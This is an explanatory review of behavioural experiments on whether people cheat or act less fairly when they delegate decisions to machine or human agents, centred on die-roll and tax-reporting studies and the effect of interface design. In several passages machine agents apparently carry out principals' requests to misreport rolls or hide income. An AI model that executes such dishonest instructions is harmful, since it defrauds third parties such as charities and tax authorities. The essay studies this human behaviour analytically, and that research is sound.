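# Does handing decisions to AI agents make people more or less ethical?

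## What counts as handing over a decision, and how is ethical behaviour measured?

Machine delegation means letting software take or report a decision on one's behalf. It is already common, and examples in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* include managing investments, screening job candidates and filling out tax forms. Psychologists and economists have run experiments to find out whether people behave better or worse when they delegate decisions this way, with conflicting results. Some of the conflict is about facts, but some arises because researchers use the same terms while comparing different things or measuring different virtues.

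*Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) reports the launch of an AI agent that supposedly does nearly all the work of preparing a 1040, the standard US income tax return for individuals. Suppose a gardener whose clients paid her $40,000 by bank transfer and $3,000 in cash uses similar software and types "leave out the cash". She is the principal, who gives the instructions, and the software is the agent, which acts for her. An accountant doing the same job would also be an agent, so this report uses "human agent" and "machine agent" where the difference matters. The line she typed is the request, whether the software drops the $3,000, enters it anyway, or returns an objection. Compliance is the share of requests of a given kind that agents carry out. If a hundred people typed that line and seventy returns went out without the cash, compliance would be 70%.

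Experimenters have counted quite minimal delegation as handing over a decision. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) deliberately used machine agents with next to no autonomy. The participant fixed every choice and the program delivered it, so one could object that participants handed over only the delivery. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had people pick a ready-made agent or adjust a template, then gave them no further say. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) included principals who set only a broad aim and left the machine to work out the steps. These designs differ in explicitness, meaning how precisely the interface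 makes the principal specify what the agent will do. The gardener was explicit, but if she had typed "get me the biggest refund you can", she might have ended up with the same false return without ever mentioning the cash.

### Three comparisons that headlines run together

A headline such as "AI makes people cheat" could describe at least three different findings.

It could mean that the gardener would have declared the cash if she had filled in the form herself, but tells the software to leave it out. This compares acting oneself with instructing a machine.

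It could also mean that she asks the software for something she would not ask of an accountant. To show that the machine itself matters, a researcher has to compare instructing a machine with instructing a human. If she would say the same thing to the accountant, her conduct may change simply because she has a go-between. The comparison was awkward to run when people had to program machines but could simply talk to humans. As Köbis and colleagues point out, language models (the systems behind chatbots) now accept ordinary sentences, so an experimenter can keep the form of the instruction the same and change only who receives it.

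The headline could also mean that she makes the same request of both, and the accountant refuses but the software complies. Here the gap is between what the principal requests and what the agent does.

These measures can give very different results, as some invented figures show. Of 100 gardeners who fill in the form by hand, 10 leave out the cash. Of 100 who use an accountant, 30 ask to leave it out, and the accountants agree in 10 cases. Of 100 who use software, 30 ask and the software complies in 27 cases. Attempted cheating is therefore three times as common with software as with filing by hand, but no more common than with accountants. The number of false returns rises from 10 to 27 with software and stays at 10 with accountants.

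If people can choose whether to use the software, those who choose it may already have been readier to cheat, which would make delegators look worse even if the software changed nobody. To address this, Köbis and colleagues ran one study in which the people assigned to delegate had to do so, and another in which delegation was optional. The distinction between a change in people and a change in the mix of people also matters over longer periods. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, holds each person's preferences fixed during an interaction and lets only the mix of types in the population shift. It therefore concerns how a society could become more or less moral without delegation altering anyone's conscience, which most experiments do not test.

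The cases so far involve acting through a machine, which is different from acting towards one. If the gardener sells an old mower online and a program haggles for the buyer, she is dealing with someone else's agent and hasn't delegated anything herself. De Melo and colleagues varied the two independently, so that participants dealt either in person or through a program, and so did their counterparts. The claim that people are less fair when AI is involved could refer to AI on either side of the exchange, and evidence about one side doesn't carry over to the other.

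### Reporting a die roll or an income

The usual test of honesty comes from Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*. Students in Zurich rolled a die where nobody could see it and typed in the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters told them to roll again as often as they liked, to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. The extra rolls were partly meant to make lying easier, because a student could report a good number from a later roll. Researchers use the term "moral wiggle room" for features like this, which let people act selfishly while still feeling or looking decent.

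Köbis and colleagues used ten rolls and a simpler scale, on which a report of 1 earns one US cent and a report of 6 earns six. A fair die averages 3.5, so ten honest reports earn 35 cents on average, while ten reports of 6 earn 60. Someone with average luck therefore gains about 25 cents by reporting all 6s, which is a small temptation, but there is no penalty for lying. The researchers class a set of reports as honest if it matches the rolls, as full cheating if every report is a 6, and as partial cheating if the total is too high but some reports are below 6.

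When people roll a die in private, researchers can't prove that any one person lied. Someone who claims 45 cents for ten rolls may have been lucky. Researchers can detect lying in a group, though, because luck averages out. *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* explains that they compare the average report with the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Honest individuals' totals for ten rolls have a standard deviation of about 5.4 cents, so the average total across 100 honest people will fall within about one cent of 35 roughly 95% of the time. If the average is 40, some of the 100 people lied, but the data don't show which ones.

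Researchers can sometimes estimate the share of people who lie, too. Suppose each person rolls a die once, and a share *d* of people would report a 6 whatever they rolled, while everyone else is truthful. The share of reported sixes will then be 1/6 + (5/6)*d*. If a third of the reports are sixes, *d* is one fifth. This estimate is wrong if some people lie by smaller amounts, such as reporting a 2 as a 4, so researchers look at how often each number is reported, not just the sixes.

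Identifying an individual cheater requires a different design. In Hanna and Wang's *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014), each participant rolled a die 42 times, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013). An honest total averages 147 points, and only about one honest person in fifty would exceed 169, so a higher total is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof. Köbis and colleagues got proof by showing the die on the participant's own screen. Everyone saw the same ten rolls (6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1, 3), which add up to 35, so a reported total of 36 is either a lie or a typing error. But this makes the rolls less private, and the researchers acknowledge that people tend to be more honest with on-screen rolls than with real dice. When participants who report their own rolls appear very honest, the on-screen design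 may be part of the reason.

Delegation makes it easier in one respect to detect dishonesty by individuals, because the principal's instructions are recorded. "Always report a 6" is a dishonest request whatever the die shows. Vaguer instructions need interpreting, so Köbis and colleagues asked principals what they had expected the agent to report for each roll, and had outside raters and a language model classify the instructions separately.

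A report that looks truthful may have little to do with honesty. Someone who rolls a 1 and claims a 4, when a 5 pays the most, may be ashamed of lying or may just not want to look greedy. To separate these motives, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran a version without a die, in which students chose a payment between 0 and 5 francs. The students had nothing to lie about, so anyone who took less than 5 had a reason other than shame about lying.

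The tax report is closer to the gardener's situation. In Köbis and colleagues' version, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their earnings and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Someone who earned 100 cents kept 65 by declaring all of it, 82.5 by declaring half, and 100 by declaring nothing. The experimenters knew what each participant had earned, so they could see every lie. A false tax report lets people keep money they worked for at a charity's expense, whereas a false die report takes a few cents from a research budget.

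### Splitting money and paying into a pot

Nobody needs to lie in the fairness games. In the ultimatum game a proposer receives a sum and offers part of it to a responder, who accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The impunity game takes away that threat, since the proposer keeps their own share either way. In the dictator game the responder has no move to make at all. de Melo and colleagues used the first two and gave proposers 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. After an offer of 4 tickets, proposer and responder would end up with the following:

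| Game | If the responder accepts | If the responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 16 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Impunity | 16 and 4 | 16 and 0 |
| Dictator | 16 and 4 | No refusal possible |

de Melo and colleagues follow the convention in behavioural economics, by which people are fair if they offer something near an even split and refuse offers that fall well short of one. The convention has its oddities. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may show a sense of fairness or merely a fear of refusal, which is the reason for running the impunity game beside it. And a responder who turns down 4 tickets in the ultimatum game scores as fair for an act that destroys all 20.

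In these experiments, cooperation means bearing a private cost so that a group does better. The threshold public goods game measures this by having members pay into a common project that yields nothing until their payments reach a set level. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a simple version with language models as players. Each of ten players can contribute up to 20 tokens a round and keeps the rest. Once total contributions reach 800, a figure the players don't know, each player receives 40 tokens in every remaining round. The group reaches 800 in four rounds if everyone gives the full amount, or five if one player gives nothing and the others give the full amount. Assuming that payments start the round after, the free rider ends up 40 tokens better off than under full cooperation, and each of the other nine ends up 60 worse off.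 Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a harsher related game, the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group that misses its target risks losing what its members kept.

These measures cover different behaviour, so a person can do well on one and badly on another. The dictator who keeps all 20 tickets has not lied. Someone who overstates a die roll to get more money from a university may still split a windfall evenly with a stranger. Two firms that agree to keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Even two tests of the same virtue can give different results. Hanna and Wang found that Indian students who cheated on the dice task were more likely to want government jobs, but behaviour in a more explicit corruption game had no systematic relation to wanting one.

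The same people could both cheat more and be fairer when they act through machines, because studies measure the two with different tasks. Research on cheating mostly uses dice-rolling and tax-reporting tasks, while research on fairness and cooperation mostly uses tasks in which people split money or contribute to a common pot.

### Answering in the moment and answering in advance

The last distinction is whether a person decides before or after seeing what the other party did. In direct response, the responder sees an offer of, say, 4 tickets and then accepts or rejects it. Under the strategy method, the responder states beforehand what they will do for every possible offer. With 20 tickets there are 21 possible offers, from 0 to 20, so the responder gives 21 answers, and the one that matches the actual offer takes effect. Economists like the method because it also shows how people would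 react to offers that proposers rarely make.

The strategy method, in which people report their decisions in advance, involves no agent but is very close to programming one. In one experiment by de Melo and colleagues, two groups of responders worked through the same list of possible offers. The researchers told one group that they were customising an agent to represent them, and told the other only to report their decisions in advance. A third group responded directly. Comparing the three groups can separate the effect of having an agent from the effect of having to decide early.

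The die-roll experiments have no such middle group. A principal who writes rules for the machine chooses what it will report for each of the six faces before seeing a roll, while a person reporting for themselves sees each roll first. The two conditions therefore differ in when the person decides as well as in who reports.

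## Do people behave worse when they act through another person?

The prediction that machines would make people less honest came from older research on human intermediaries. That research starts from the fact that many people turn down money they could get by lying or short-changing someone. The usual explanation is that they are uncomfortable seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest or unfair. People behave well when this discomfort outweighs the money, so anything that reduces the discomfort should lead some of them to behave badly for the same amount of money.

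Using an intermediary could make it easier to behave badly in three ways. Suppose a gardener with $3,000 in cash income has an accountant do her taxes. She may avoid asking what the accountant did about the cash, so that she doesn't know. She may ask only for the biggest refund possible, with a good idea of what the accountant will do to get it. Or she may explicitly tell the accountant to leave out the cash, and count on other people, and perhaps her own conscience, to blame the accountant. Real cases usually mix all three. Experiments have partly separated them, though the best evidence on not knowing comes from an experiment without an intermediary.

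### Not knowing

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a dictator game with only two options. In the open version, participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. Being fair cost them $1 and gave the stranger $4 more. In the hidden version they still saw that option A paid them $6 and option B paid them $5, but they didn't see what the stranger would get. There were two equally likely cases:

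| | Option A (self and stranger) | Option B (self and stranger) |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 and $1 | $5 and $5 |
| Interests agree | $6 and $5 | $5 and $1 |

Participants could find out which case they were in by clicking a button, which cost nothing.

Anyone who cares how the stranger does should click. A participant who looks and then picks whatever is better for the stranger earns $5.50 on average, and the stranger gets $5. A participant who takes the $6 without looking leaves the stranger with $3 on average, so not looking earns an extra 50 cents and costs the stranger $2. Yet 44% of participants didn't look, according to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. Dana and colleagues found that participants were significantly less generous than in the open version, and concluded that many people are fair in the open version mainly because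 they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or to others.

Researchers call this wilful ignorance, which means avoiding easily available information about how one's actions affect other people. It gives a person moral wiggle room because it provides quite a good excuse. For someone who hasn't looked, A and B both leave the stranger with $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar seems to hurt nobody.

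The basic finding has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, where even the experimenters could not link a choice to a person, which suggests that self-image matters and not just reputation. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 later studies and found that 45% of participants (1,492 of 3,332) stayed ignorant of the consequences, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. The largest meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. Vu, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that 55% of participants chose the generous option when they knew the consequences, and 39% when they could avoid knowing.

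It is harder to establish that the ignorance is wilful, since some participants may simply not bother with the button. As evidence that it is, Vu reports that participants who chose to look and found a conflict were 7 percentage points more likely to share than participants who were given the information automatically. People who look are more generous than average, which would be odd if looking depended only on paying attention.

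A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that nearly half of the people who didn't look would have shared if they had been given the information. If 60 in every 100 people look and 62% of those share, that makes about 37 people. When everyone has the information, 55 in 100 share, so the other 18 must come from the 40 who would not have looked. Apparently, then, not all of those 40 were determined to take the money, but the calculation doesn't show why they didn't look.

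In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) argue that researchers have been too quick to assume people avoid information to excuse selfishness. A participant who skips the button out of boredom also looks selfish, because the $6 option is the only sensible choice without the hidden information. They had the same people make three kinds of decision, with the option to leave some payoffs hidden. In the first, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In the second, they divided it between two charities, where one option was fairer and the other raised more in total. In the third, one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other.

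Some people apparently avoid information because they would rather not face a hard choice, even on someone else's behalf. When they stood to gain, 23% stayed ignorant, compared with 20% when they were choosing between a fair and an efficient donation. The rate fell to 13% when there was nothing to trade off. If people mainly wanted an excuse, ignorance should have been much less common once their own money was not at stake.

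Some participants did look for an excuse. About 17% chose generously when they could see everything and selfishly when they could avoid seeing, while 3% did the reverse. Of the decisions to stay ignorant when participants' own money was at stake, 41% came from people who stayed ignorant only in that situation. Just over half of those people also switched from generous to selfish, so by the strictest count only about a fifth of the decisions to stay ignorant look like excuses. That count is probably too strict, because someone who is generally careless about clicking buttons may still welcome an excuse when money is at stake.

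Defaults also strongly affect whether people stay ignorant. In an experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and was lowest when the information appeared unless they declined it. Laziness may contribute, but it doesn't explain why people readily click to reveal information hidden by default when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice.

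### Not specifying

A principal can also leave a decision to an agent while knowing roughly what the agent will decide. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired human agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to a summary by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, principals tended to pick the agents who would give least.

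A principal in this experiment never has to tell an agent to give the recipient nothing. The principal can drop an agent who gives away $3 and hire one who gives away $1, and an agent who wants more work can infer that they should give less. The recipient ends up with almost nothing, even though nobody has requested anything unfair. Of the experiments on human delegation, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of not giving explicit instructions, but it doesn't do so completely because the agent also shares the responsibility. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) attributes the result to the principal feeling less responsible and the agent feeling like someone carrying out orders.

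Experiments on lying have the same difficulty. *Avoiding lying* (Erat, 2013) found that a significant fraction of people employed an agent to lie for them when they could have lied themselves, and that the fraction depended on the incentives. These people may have wanted to avoid deciding on the lie, to avoid telling it, or to have someone else to blame.

Gawn and Innes (2019) found in *Lying through others* that people were more willing to send a lie through a delegate than to send it directly. Vagueness can't fully explain why people behave worse through others, since a principal who sends a lie through a delegate knows what the lie is. Having another person deliver the lie seems to make lying less unpleasant, perhaps because liars then blame themselves less.

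Köbis and colleagues based their prediction about machines mostly on how vague people's instructions can be. They reasoned that writing out every false report for a program is about as hard morally as lying in person, but that someone who sets a general goal or picks training examples can leave the dishonest part to the program. If so, cheating should depend on the interface, and using a machine should make little difference when people still have to spell everything out.

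### Not being blamed

Bartling and Fischbacher ran the cleanest experiment on blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a principal, a possible agent and two receivers. Each group had 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each, and two ways to split them. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave the principal and the agent 9 each and the receivers 1 each. In the main version, the principal could choose a split or hand the choice to the agent, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one randomly chosen receiver could spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. The researchers used these deductions to measure blame.

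When principals chose the unfair split themselves, receivers took 4.27 points from them on average. When the agent chose it, receivers took 3.96 points from the agent and only 1.31 from the principal who had delegated the choice.

This made delegation the most profitable choice. Principals who chose the unfair split kept 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points, and those who chose the fair split kept about 4.80. Agents chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a principal who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points. Many principals seem to have anticipated this. When receivers could punish, 56% of principals delegated, compared with 17% when they couldn't. The two versions were otherwise the same, so the wish to avoid punishment accounts for the difference.

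When groups played ten rounds with changing members, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not start to punish delegating principals more.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that receivers punish the principal so lightly because they blame each person according to how much that person's choice raised the chance of an unfair split. In the main version, 39% of all groups ended up with an unfair split, compared with 40% of the groups whose principal delegated. If receivers expected roughly these rates, delegating raised the chance by about one percentage point, and the agent's unfair choice raised it by the other 60. The principal would then deserve about 2% of the blame. Of the points receivers took from the pair, however, 25% came from the principal, perhaps because a principal who wanted a fair split could have chosen it directly. Even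 so, this measure of blame predicted punishment better than measures based on inequality or intentions.

The researchers also replaced the agent with a die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. After an unfair roll, receivers took 2.98 points from the principal, compared with 4.64 when the principal chose the unfair split directly. Using a die thus reduced the punishment of principals by about a third, even though nobody can sensibly blame a die. A human agent reduced it much more, so it is somewhat unclear how much a machine agent would reduce it.

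*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that people can shift blame to an intermediary who can choose only between two unfair outcomes. Dictators who delegated to such an intermediary received less punishment and earned more than dictators who made the selfish choice directly. Receivers also punished the intermediary more than they did when the dictator chose, unless the intermediary could only start a random draw.

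Delegating a decision may protect a principal where delegating only the announcement of bad news does not. *Shifting Blame?* (2017) reports that sending a spokesperson to announce one's own decision led to more punishment. The spokespersons were more likely to express regret, while decision makers were more likely to explain why the decision was necessary. Receivers seem to have taken the regret for an attempt to shift blame.

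### When delegation does no harm

Shifting blame is unattractive behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the people on the receiving end do worse. Bartling and Fischbacher's four main versions show how often groups ended up with each split, and who chose it:

| Version | Principal chose fair | Agent chose fair | Fair in total | Principal chose unfair | Agent chose unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
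| No punishment, no delegation | 35% | – | 35% | 65% | – |
| No punishment, delegation possible | 17% | 3% | 20% | 66% | 14% |
| Punishment, no delegation | 63% | – | 63% | 38% | – |
| Punishment, delegation possible | 28% | 33% | 61% | 17% | 22% |

Without punishment, fair outcomes were less common when principals could delegate (20%) than when they couldn't (35%). About the same share of principals chose the unfair split themselves, but fewer chose the fair split, and most of the agents who got to decide chose the unfair one. Some principals who would have chosen the fair split themselves seem to have handed the choice to an agent who didn't. They had no financial reason to delegate rather than choose the unfair split themselves, since the agent might have picked the fair split and cost them 4 points. But with only about 35 principals in each version, the difference in fair outcomes could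 easily be due to chance.

According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, Gawn and Innes similarly found that people were less generous in a dictator game with two choices when they could delegate the decision. Dictators who would have been generous when choosing directly hid behind the delegate, which eased their moral discomfort and preserved their chance of the larger payment.

When receivers could punish, the option to delegate made almost no difference to the overall share of fair splits, which was 63% without the option and 61% with it. Principals escaped most of the blame, but receivers punished the agents, who therefore had reason to choose fairly. Twelve of the 20 agents who got to decide chose the fair split, compared with one of six when there was no punishment. The threat of punishment protects receivers only if the agent minds being punished.

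Moral wiggle room also matters only to people who think the selfish choice is wrong, since others don't need an excuse. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* raises the possibility that, in some cultures and settings, an official who takes the largest bribe on offer doesn't violate any strong norm. Grossman and Hua list other settings where researchers found no effect, including some with donations and some that depend on trust, but they don't have a general explanation for these results.

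In a threshold public goods game, people may hold back because they doubt the others will contribute enough to reach the threshold, which has little to do with temptation. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani found that delegation helped groups in such games coordinate and increased their contributions, according to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, who describe this as electoral delegation, in which one delegate acts for several people. Such a delegate can remove the doubt about what the others will do, whereas the agent in a dictator game mostly gives people someone else to blame. Fernández Domingos and colleagues concluded that the effects of delegation may depend on the context, and that it may be particularly well suited to coordination problems.

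## Do people ask machines to cheat more than they cheat themselves?

In the experiments with human agents, principals could usually avoid asking outright for the selfish act and could also blame someone else for it. Köbis and colleagues mainly studied what happens when people can avoid asking outright and the agents are machines. They used the ten-roll task, in which honest reports earn 35 cents on average and reporting a 6 every time earns 60. Some people reported their own rolls, while others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how explicit the instructions to the machine had to be.

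### Three ways to instruct a machine

Study 1 had 597 participants in the United States, each randomly assigned to one of four versions. In the version without a machine, participants watched ten rolls on screen and entered each result. In the other three, they read an explanation of a simple program and watched a short looping animation of how it worked, then had to delegate all ten reports to it.

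In rule-based instruction, participants filled in the number the machine should report for each of the six faces. An honest participant entered 1 for a 1, 2 for a 2 and so on. Someone who wanted the full 60 cents had to enter five false numbers.

To instruct the machine by example, which the researchers call supervised learning, participants chose one of three sets of past reports for it to learn from. In one set the reports always matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes higher, and in the third they were always 6. Each set showed ten rolls but only five of the reports, partly to mimic how programmers look at a sample of their data. The machine then raised the rolls at random, by more or less depending on the set, so even someone who picked the all-6 set could not be sure of 60 cents. When the researchers showed the sets to a separate group, the most common guesses about how the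 machine would behave were right. Participants may therefore have been unsure about individual reports, but most probably knew whether they were asking for lies.

For goal-based instruction, participants set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues gave each position a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly chosen reports until the total matched the target. Participants saw only the dial and its two labels.

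Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, but participants assigned a machine could report the rolls themselves instead. Its figures for machines include only those who delegated.

| Who reported, and how | People (Study 1, Study 2) | Honest (approx.) | 95% confidence interval, Study 1 | 95% confidence interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 152, 205 | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Machine, rule for each face | 142, 104 | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
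| Machine, choice of examples | 150, 103 | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Machine, dial | 153, 99 | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The two studies agree closely, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of the differences between the rows.

### What the researchers expected, and what surprised them

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be less honest with the example sets and the dial, because both offer deniability. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" can claim to have asked only for a good result. The behavioural economist Agne Kajackaite, who took no part in the research, gives a similar explanation in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*. She says that lying damages people's self-image, but may damage it less if they only nudge someone else to lie, and perhaps less still if they nudge a machine.

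Honesty fell to about 75% among people who wrote rules, although the researchers had expected them to be about as honest as people who reported their own rolls. The odds of being honest were about six times as high for people who reported their own rolls.

In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan suggests that a machine acts as a psychological buffer even when people give it explicit instructions. She says shoplifting feels different from sending a drone into the shop to fetch the item. She may be right, but this is an explanation after the fact, and the rule writers' situation differed in other ways too. They decided before seeing any rolls and settled all ten reports at once, whereas people who cheat when reporting their own rolls have to tell a new lie each time. The form may also have given some people the idea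 of cheating, because asking which number to report after a 1 implies that the answer could be something else. And anyone who misread the form would have counted as a cheat if their mistakes raised the total.

Honesty is about 80 percentage points lower among people using the dial than among people reporting their own rolls. It is already about 20 points lower among people using rules, which leave nothing vague, so deniability can't explain that part of the drop. Deniability could explain most of the remaining 60 points, but only if nothing else about the dial encourages cheating.

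### How much of the result is due to the dial?

Köbis and colleagues counted dial users as honest only if they chose "maximize accuracy". They counted the profit end as full cheating and the five positions in between as partial cheating. In a later experiment with the same kind of dial, the mildest of these positions had a target of 39, so a participant could be counted among the 85% classed as dishonest for requesting four extra cents.

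The coding was just as strict in the other versions, where reporting a single 3 as a 4 also counted as partial cheating. But people who report their own rolls can be honest by copying what they see, while six of the dial's seven positions are dishonest. Someone who set the dial at random would have had a one in seven (14%) chance of counting as honest, and the researchers found almost exactly that share of honest people. With the example sets, the chance was one in three, and the researchers found that about 50% were honest.

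Careless settings can't be the whole explanation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, between a third and a half of the dishonest dial users chose the setting for maximum cheating. If people had set the dial at random, only a sixth of the dishonest ones would have ended up at that setting.

Köbis and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the numbers reported instead of the three categories, and their main findings held. A rough calculation shows that this is to be expected. If all the dishonest rule writers asked only for 6s, their group would average 35 + 0.25 × 25, or about 41 cents. If only a third of the dishonest dial users chose maximum profit and the rest chose the mildest dishonest position, the dial group, with 84% dishonest, would still average 35 + 0.28 × 25 + 0.56 × 4, or about 44 cents. Even on these assumptions, which make the dial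 look as harmless as possible, people asked for more unearned money with it than with rules. The difference is therefore real, but comparing 85% with 5% makes it look larger than it is.

Another concern is that the labels didn't mention lying. Making a profit is a respectable aim in a paid online study, and some participants may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't offer the option if it were wrong. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with a dial that ran from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit". This makes it unlikely that the word "accuracy" confused people, but the new labels didn't mention lying either.

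In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) used labels that mentioned cheating for some participants. All 788 participants instructed a machine with a seven-point slider. For some, the slider ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", as before, and for others it ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating".

| Labels | Chose full accuracy | Chose the midpoint | Chose maximum over-reporting | Average bonus |
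|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and profit | 11% | 20% | 31% | 51p |
| Honesty and cheating | 30% | 20% | 20% | 46p |

The blunter labels nearly tripled the share of people who chose full accuracy. Even so, 70% of the people who saw those labels asked for at least some over-reporting. No group in this experiment reported their own rolls, but only 5% of the people who did so in Studies 1 and 2 cheated.

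Part of the remaining gap may come from the slider. Its seven positions had targets of 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60 pence, so people choosing at random would have earned about 48p on average. With the labels "honesty" and "cheating", participants earned slightly less than that. They were not choosing at random, since far more of them chose full honesty than chance would predict, and many could explain their choice. One wanted "to maximise the bonus without straying too far from accuracy". But a slider makes that sort of compromise very easy to express, whereas a person reporting their own rolls has to decide which ones to lie about.

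### Does it matter whether people know what the machine will do?

Deniability could mean that people who delegate don't know exactly what the machine will do, or that they know but haven't had to spell it out. Engelmann and colleagues tested whether ignorance matters by giving half of their participants a table of ten example rolls, showing what the machine would report for each. The reports and their total changed as participants moved the slider, so they could see exactly which lies each position would produce.

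Participants who had the table looked at 7.5 positions on average before deciding, compared with 2.8 among those without it, and they were better at predicting what they would earn. But they cheated about as much. The average setting was 4.28 out of 7 with the table and 4.09 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Ignorance therefore doesn't seem necessary for people to request cheating. In the dictator games with hidden payoffs, many people chose not to look, and people were more generous when they were given the information anyway. In this experiment, people looked at the false reports and then requested them. They still avoided entering a false number themselves, so the remaining explanation is that people mind stating a lie more than knowing about it. The effect of the labels fits this explanation, because moving a slider towards "maximize cheating" is close to stating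 the lie. Participants also rated a high setting as less permissible with those labels, whereas the table made no difference to their ratings.

Another possibility is that the labels simply reminded people that over-reporting is wrong. The original comparison between interfaces can't isolate a psychological mechanism either because, as Engelmann and colleagues point out, writing six rules, picking one of three data sets and moving a slider differ in too many ways. Their experiment is a useful check on the dial result, but it isn't independent, because two of its five authors also worked on the original study.

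### Asking in ordinary language

Ordinary language lets people be as vague as they like, and Köbis and colleagues had listed it among the interfaces that should make cheating easier to request. In Study 3a, 390 participants did the die-roll task three ways, in random order. They reported ten rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a human agent and wrote instructions for a chatbot. Only one of the three, picked at random, counted towards their pay. Before each task, they watched videos with examples of honest reporting, partial cheating and full cheating. The researchers first classified the requests by what participants said they had wanted.

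By this measure, 25% of the requests were dishonest, about the same as with rules and far below the example sets and the dial. A language model classified 26% of the instructions as dishonest based on their wording. Human readers classified 40% as dishonest, mainly because they saw partial cheating in 25% of the instructions, while principals admitted to it in only 10%.

Scientific American quotes one principal from the later tax experiment who wrote bluntly, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another, in the die-roll task, told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". People can easily write a hint like that and later claim they meant it honestly, so 25% is probably an underestimate. Still, even the readers' 40% is lower than the rate for the example sets.

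This is hard to reconcile with the deniability explanation. If people cheat whenever they can be vague, an empty text box should produce about as much cheating as a dial. It may produce less because the dial offers the profitable lie ready-made, while the text box requires people to write their own request. They already had the idea, since the videos had just shown them examples of dishonest instructions, but many people may be reluctant to write such a request even when they could phrase it as a hint. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared a dial with a text box while keeping everything else the same.

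The researchers had also predicted more dishonest requests to machines than to people, but they found no clear difference in the die-roll task. Each participant wrote instructions for both a machine and a person, which makes small differences easier to detect. But some participants may have written much the same thing twice, to save effort or to seem consistent, and that would hide a difference.

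### Taxes that go to a charity

Study 4a used the tax task, in which 35% of declared earnings goes to the Red Cross. The researchers recruited 993 people but excluded 41 probable bots and 257 people whose instructions made no sense for the task, mostly because they had misunderstood it. The remaining 695 wrote 1,390 requests, of which 1,083 were honest, 162 asked the agent to declare part of the income and 145 asked it to declare nothing. So 22% of the requests were dishonest, close to the rate in the die-roll task.

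This time, principals intended machine agents to declare less of their income on average (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%). On earnings of $100, they would have hidden $17.10 through a machine and $15.00 through a person, and the extra $2.10 would have saved them about 74 cents in tax. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and Köbis and colleagues note that a two-point fall in tax compliance would cost a real tax authority a great deal of money.

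The gap appears only in what principals later said they had intended. Human readers and a language model judged the instructions without knowing whether they were for a person or a machine, and neither found the ones for machines more dishonest. Principals may have expected a machine to lie more in response to the same hint, or they may have been more willing to admit wanting a machine to lie than wanting a person to.

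These studies therefore provide much better evidence that people ask machines to cheat more than they cheat themselves than that they ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people to. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) overstates even the first claim when it describes the experiments as showing that delegation "will increase the likelihood of dishonest behaviour". The original paper's title uses "can increase", which is more accurate because the drop in honesty in Studies 1 and 2 ranged from 20 to 80 points depending on the interface, and lying always paid.

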